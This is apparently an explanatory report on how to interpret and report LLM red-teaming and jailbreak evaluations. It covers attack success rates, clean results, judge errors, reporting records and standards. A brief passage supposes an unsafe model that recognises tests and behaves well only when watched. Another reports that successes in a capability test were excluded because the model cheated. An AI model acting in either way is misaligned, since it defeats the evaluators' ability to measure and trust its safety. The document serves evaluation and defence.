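Suppose the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but also against 90% of safe ones. A failure is then equally likely against either kind, so the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 and the failure is no evidence either way. Interpreting a clean result therefore requires the success rates against both unsafe and safe models. If those rates are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of the campaign that separates the models well.

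A clean result on a fixed list of prompts can be much weaker evidence still. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by only 0.77. Matching the single campaign with rates of 90% and 10% would take about 4,400 prompts. A list works well for more common failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts cuts the odds to about one fourteenth of what they were.

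Kaur concludes that for common failures, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. But if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safe one two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence of safety. A single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the single failure is the stronger evidence.

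The amount of evidence a decision needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, it needs results that are at most 1/100 as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Three failed campaigns would be enough if each had a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. If the regulator used a list of prompts instead, it would need 915 prompts without a failure, assuming an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe model on half as many. It would need about 92,000 if the unsafe rate was one in 10,000 and the safe rate was again half that.

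The method's weak point is estimating q₁ and q₀. Kaur proposes measuring q₁ on a *positive control*, a model known to be vulnerable, and admits that q₀ is harder to estimate. Both estimates would come from small samples. If nine of ten campaigns against vulnerable models succeed, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ were 55% and q₀ still 10%, one failed campaign would only halve the odds that the model is vulnerable. Kaur's percentages are illustrative and don't come from a real red team.

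### When attempts aren't independent

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both rely on independent trials, and red teaming often breaks that assumption.

Kaur counts an expert's 100 linked attempts as one trial because an adaptive attacker's attempts build on one another. Another trial requires a fresh start with a different person or seed. Suppose an attacker makes 200 linked attempts in each of 40 scenarios and never succeeds. Dividing 3 by all 8,000 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.04%. Counting 40 searches instead gives an upper limit of about 7% on the chance that a new search succeeds, which is usually what a defender wants to know. After only five failed searches, that limit is 45%.

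Related prompts have a milder effect. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4. The prompts would then provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit for a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model of the clusters. The team can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every outcome is the same, so it has to use another test, such as the same prompts on a weaker model.

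Kaur's example of unclear reporting is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. It reports that on four of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for this per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a single response was harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

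If a model recognises tests, its responses to different prompts are dependent, and adding prompts can't remove that dependence. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising a test and behaving well on every prompt. It then has at least a 50% chance of producing a clean result, so a clean result can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, whether the test has 100 prompts or a million. A positive control won't reveal this problem if the control model doesn't recognise tests, and the measured q₁ will then be too high for the real target.

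### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Confidence intervals cover only chance variation under a model of how the data arose, so they don't account for a test that measures the wrong quantity. In the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge made different mistakes on two equally vulnerable models, so the expected success rates were 46% and 60%. With 10,000 responses from each model, the difference would be 14 points, plus or minus 1.4. It would be statistically significant, and a second team with the same judge would find it again, although the true difference is zero. More data also wouldn't have fixed the comparison between 392 responses per goal and one response per goal.

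The same applies to a clean result on requests that don't resemble real ones. If a model fails only on requests in a language that the test left out, its true failure rate on the test is zero, and no calculation from the test can bound its failure rate in use. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, most of those queries were ordinary use, so the prompts might still resemble what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

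Tests with a known answer can reveal some validity errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be false. Kaplan's earlier method, which it adapts, also included positive controls, where the test should find a difference. A red team could run both checks on its attack and judge. The first would reveal error bars that are too narrow, and the second would reveal a procedure too weak to find real failures. Neither would catch a judge that treats two models differently, because that bias doesn't appear when a model is compared with itself.

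## Reporting a result so that others can compare it

A reader can check for mismatched quantities, a biased judge or a badly chosen list of goals only if the team publishes enough about its test, and many teams don't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks often define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. Unless the team logged its data in fine detail, researchers usually can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards.

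### The minimum record

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* ends with a list of what another researcher needs to check an ASR and repeat the test. This table combines that list with recommendations from Chouldechova et al. and Feffer et al.

| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | What counts as success, who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and change | Readers need to know what the number estimates |
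| Target | Exact version, test dates, settings, system prompt, tools, safeguards | Providers change systems without renaming them |
| Goals | Number, source, categories, selection rule, the policy they break | A different mix can reverse a ranking |
| Attackers | People or software, expertise, instructions, pay, time, computing | A stronger attacker raises the rate on the same model |
| Attempts | Number per goal, stopping rule, errors and retries, results for plain requests with the same number of tries | Extra tries raise the rate without a better attack |
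| Judge | Version, instructions, threshold, error rates by model and attack | Uneven errors can create a false difference |
| Results by goal | The outcome of every attempt, in order | Others can recalculate the rate for a different budget |
| Uncertainty | The interval, its method, and the sources of variation it covers | Readers can tell whether chance could explain a gap |

The definition of success has to fit the harm. Instructions for a weapon may help an attacker only if they are correct and usable, whereas a harassing message can do harm by itself. The record should also state how the team averaged its results. Suppose an attack achieves 9 of 90 fraud goals and 5 of 10 harassment goals. The attack success rate is 14% if every goal has equal weight, but 30% if every category does.

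Feffer and colleagues say that results can't be interpreted without the instructions that produced them. This is reasonable for a claim about how often a failure occurs, but too strong for a finding that a failure can occur, which a saved conversation can prove. Some of the red-teaming efforts they reviewed published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing any instructions. Time limits in these efforts ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

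The budget matters because success may still be rising when it runs out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do.

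The stopping rule affects later rescoring with a different judge. If a search ends as soon as the original judge marks a response as a success, a stricter judge may reject that response and count the goal as a failure, even though the next attempt might have succeeded.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend having the judge score the same saved responses more than once to check that its verdicts are stable. They want teams to report this stability separately from the judge's agreement with independent labels, since a judge can be consistently wrong. They also want teams to disclose whether the judge helped guide the attack. Teams should list any successes that people later rejected, because these can change a result greatly. For example, OpenAI reports that in a capability test by the evaluator METR, GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate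 fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that involved cheating.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a team announces: "Model A: 12% attack success." A reader can't tell whether the 12% refers to goals or attempts, how many tries the attacker had, or whether the safeguards were on. With the record filled in, the same invented result might read:

> Between November 2 and 6, 2026, an automated attacker obtained usable help from Model A with 24 of 200 fraud requests (12%, 95% interval 8% to 17%). We tested version 2.1 through its public interface, with default settings and the provider's filters on. We drew the requests at random from 5,000 that the provider's policy forbids. The attacker couldn't see the system prompt and made five attempts at each request, even after a success. Our judge flagged 48 of the 1,000 responses, and two people confirmed 38 of those as successes. They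 found no successes in a random sample of 300 unflagged responses. The interval accounts for the random choice of requests and random variation in the responses, but not for missed successes or differences between attackers. When we sent the same 200 requests without the attacker's changes, five times each, we obtained usable help with 3.

The longer version lets a reader calculate the success rate per attempt, 38 out of 1,000 or 3.8%. It also shows that the attack works better than repetition alone, since plain requests with the same number of tries succeeded on only 1.5% of goals.

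A reader can also estimate how many successes the judge might have missed. If a check of 300 unflagged responses finds no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or nine or ten of the 952 unflagged responses. If each of those belonged to a different failed goal, the 12% would rise to about 17%.

The full record would also contain the attacker's instructions and code, and the outcome of every attempt. These are too long for a paragraph, but they become important when a second team publishes its own number.

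### Deciding whether two results conflict

A second team reports "Model A: 31% attack success." It tested the same version with the same filters in the same week, and it also used an automated attacker and forbidden fraud requests. Its attacks succeeded on 31 of 100 requests, with an interval from 23% to 41%. This interval doesn't overlap the first team's, so the teams seem to disagree.

The second team made 20 attempts per request. According to its log, only 15 of the 100 requests had succeeded by the fifth attempt. At five attempts, the first team's rate is 12% and the second's is 15%. The difference is 3 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to 11, so the results are compatible. They don't establish close agreement, because a real difference of 10 points would also fit the data. The recalculation assumes that the second attacker would have made the same first five attempts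 under a limit of five, but an attacker that uses its early attempts to explore might have made different ones.

Now suppose that all 31 requests had succeeded by the fifth attempt. The difference would be 19 points, with an interval from about 9 to 29, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. To look for the cause, the teams could have each judge score the other team's saved responses and each attacker try the other team's requests. If the gap disappeared when both teams used the same judge, it would have come from differences in how the judges defined success or in the errors they made.

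If the gap remained after both exchanges, the second attacker would probably be better. Both rates could still be correct, because 12% is what the first attacker achieved and 31% is what the second achieved. They would conflict only if both teams claimed to measure the same thing, such as the success rate of the best available attacker. In that case, the first team's claim would be wrong even though it had counted correctly.

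### A record for one failure

An existence finding needs a shorter record because it doesn't depend on a sample of goals. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that saves the attacker's best prompt, the target's response, the type of attack and a link to the whole conversation. The platform also gives each finding a severity level and a score for how fully the target complied.

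Another team would also want to know how often the attack works when repeated. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "reproducibility rate", based on whether a failure recurs in independent trials.

After the travel company's chatbot disclosed another customer's booking, the team might replay the saved messages 20 times on the same version, with the same safeguards, and get six more disclosures. That is a repeat rate of 30%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The original success shouldn't count, because the team chose to replay that conversation after seeing it work.

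A report should list severity separately from frequency, because a single score combining them would hide the difference between a rare, serious failure and a frequent, minor one. For example, exposing a passport number once in 1,000 tries may matter more than exposing a seat number every time.

### A record for no failures

A null result needs a fuller account of effort, including who attacked, for how many hours, with what access, and how many times they started over. It also needs a positive control, in which the same people or software attack a weaker target with the same budget and judge. The team then reports how often those attacks succeeded. The control is more informative if the weaker target still has serious safeguards, since almost anyone can break a model that has none.

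The *AI Security Leaderboard* provides such a comparison. The same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and adds that it deliberately held some attacks back.

FAR.AI reports the same lower limit on cost, about $14,200, for every model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, even though its formula multiplies by the model's price per query. Readers therefore can't use the limit to tell which of two such models would be harder to break.

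### What recent reports leave out

The next table lists the main gaps in three sources from the second half of 2026. The Gray Swan column covers only the front page of its tracker as it stood in early December. That page links to a separate methodology page and longer reports on each model.

| Field | *AI Security Leaderboard* (July) | *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October) | Gray Swan, front page (December) |
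|---|---|---|---|
| Target | No major gap | Numerical precision and system prompt | Settings and safeguards |
| Goals | Text of most of the 360 goals | No gap: all 50 appear in full | Text of the goals, which are private |
| Attackers | Details of working attacks; more than one expert | Full records of each search | The attackers' instructions and expertise |
| Judge | Errors on three of the four main models | All error rates | All error rates |
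| Results by goal | Individual outcomes | Individual outcomes | Individual outcomes |
| Uncertainty | Repeats of the whole test | Repeats and intervals | Intervals |

FAR.AI's record is the most complete of the three. It gives the test week, the reasoning level and the limit on response length for each model, and it reports the judge's errors by model and type of harm, with intervals. But FAR.AI measured those errors on Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the four models in the main results.

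The missing error rates matter most for the null results. In the first round of human labelling, people marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as successful attacks that the judge had missed. Reviewers who relabelled them without seeing the earlier verdicts rejected all five. That left no real successes in the sample against either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so FAR.AI couldn't estimate how often the judge misses successes against well-defended models. FAR.AI says that judge errors don't affect its comparison between models, but its evidence on missed successes comes only from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

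FAR.AI's announcement and technical report also give different costs for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. The announcement says $24, while the report's main cost table says $206. The two figures presumably come from different calculations, but readers of the announcement can't tell which one FAR.AI used.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have everything on their own list. They ran the full experiment only once, used an unchecked judge, and didn't keep a complete history of attempts for each request. They also warn that the code for converting the judge's scores still needs checking, because the thesis behind the paper left a step out of the formula. A team that saves these records during the experiment won't have to reconstruct them later.

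Developers' system cards can be more detailed in some respects. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without dedicated defences.

### Official standards and shared templates

No official standard yet requires a record like this for red teaming. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results but covers only automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

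NIST's most detailed guidance on uncertainty is the report by Keller and colleagues. They offer statistical methods but don't set a minimum number of reruns. They also warn that common ways of reporting benchmarks can misstate uncertainty or confuse different meanings of performance.

The international network of government institutes that ran the joint tests is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which explicitly excludes red teaming, even when it is automated. Much of the guide's advice would still apply. It recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, using enough test items and trials for adequate statistical power, and documenting every change made to a test.

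The guide also distinguishes between producing responses and scoring them. Every model should always be scored the same way, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. That would allow an attacker to adapt to each target as long as the judge stays the same.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as well as validity both within the test and in real use. This requirement appears in an appendix to the code's safety chapter.

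The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have published a general specification for testing AI systems. In April 2025, work began on a specification for red teaming, which ISO/IEC plan to have cover terminology, the choice of risks and attacks, and how to carry out an assessment. As of August 2026, it was an approved work item but not yet a published standard. Another ISO/IEC proposal, for systems that take and produce text, would cover how to interpret and document red-teaming results. Neither project has yet produced a published rule on repetition or intervals.

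Industry templates are also incomplete for this purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has described how its members test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Those tests measure what a model can do, whereas red teaming of safeguards measures how easily an attacker can get the model to do it. The industry consortium MLCommons grades models against a reference model in its jailbreak benchmark, which helps readers compare models within that benchmark but not with results from elsewhere.

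OpenAI's list for outside evaluators is closer to the minimum record. It covers the claim, the content of the test, the exact system, the budget (including attempts and retries), the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and checks on validity. It has no entry for repeated runs, confidence intervals or the judge's error rates. OpenAI has an interest in what these evaluators report, because it is one of the companies they test.

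### Keeping attacks and goals secret

Publishing the whole record could help criminals by revealing working attacks, and developers could train their models on the published goals. OpenAI therefore makes its recommendations subject to security and confidentiality.

However, most of the minimum record isn't dangerous. Nobody learns how to attack a model from its version number, the number of attempts, the stopping rule or the judge's error rate. The sensitive parts are mainly the attack texts, the successful responses, some of the instructions and the most dangerous goals.

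Teams can describe their attacks by category. FAR.AI reports that its 67 building blocks consist of 23 core strategies, 21 additions that strengthen an attack, 17 ways of transforming text or media, and 6 follow-up messages. Feffer and colleagues suggest their thirteen dimensions as a minimum for describing instructions. These descriptions help readers judge whether two tests were similar, but they aren't enough for a rerun. A team that builds its own attacks from them is doing something closer to an independent replication.

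Controlled access lets others check a result more closely. FAR.AI shared an unredacted report with developers before publication, and offers it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. But the original team decides who qualifies, which could exclude a critic or an unknown researcher who would have found a mistake.

Keeping the set of goals sealed makes it harder to train a model to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason, and Gray Swan does so with its benchmarks. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. The programme isn't for red-teaming, however, and will start with models that process images and text.

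Since readers can't inspect a sealed set, an outside reviewer should check it for duplicate and harmless goals and publish the number of each. To prove that two tests used the same list without revealing it, the team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the goals. But a sealed set is no longer completely secret once a team uses it on a hosted model, because every request passes through the provider's servers. The team therefore needs either an agreement that the provider won't train on the requests or a supply of new goals.

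A third party can also rerun the test under confidentiality, using the original code and sealed goals, and publish only the counts and intervals. A developer that receives the attacks first may block them, so the third party should finish the rerun before the developer sees them, or the developer should keep the original version and its safeguards available.
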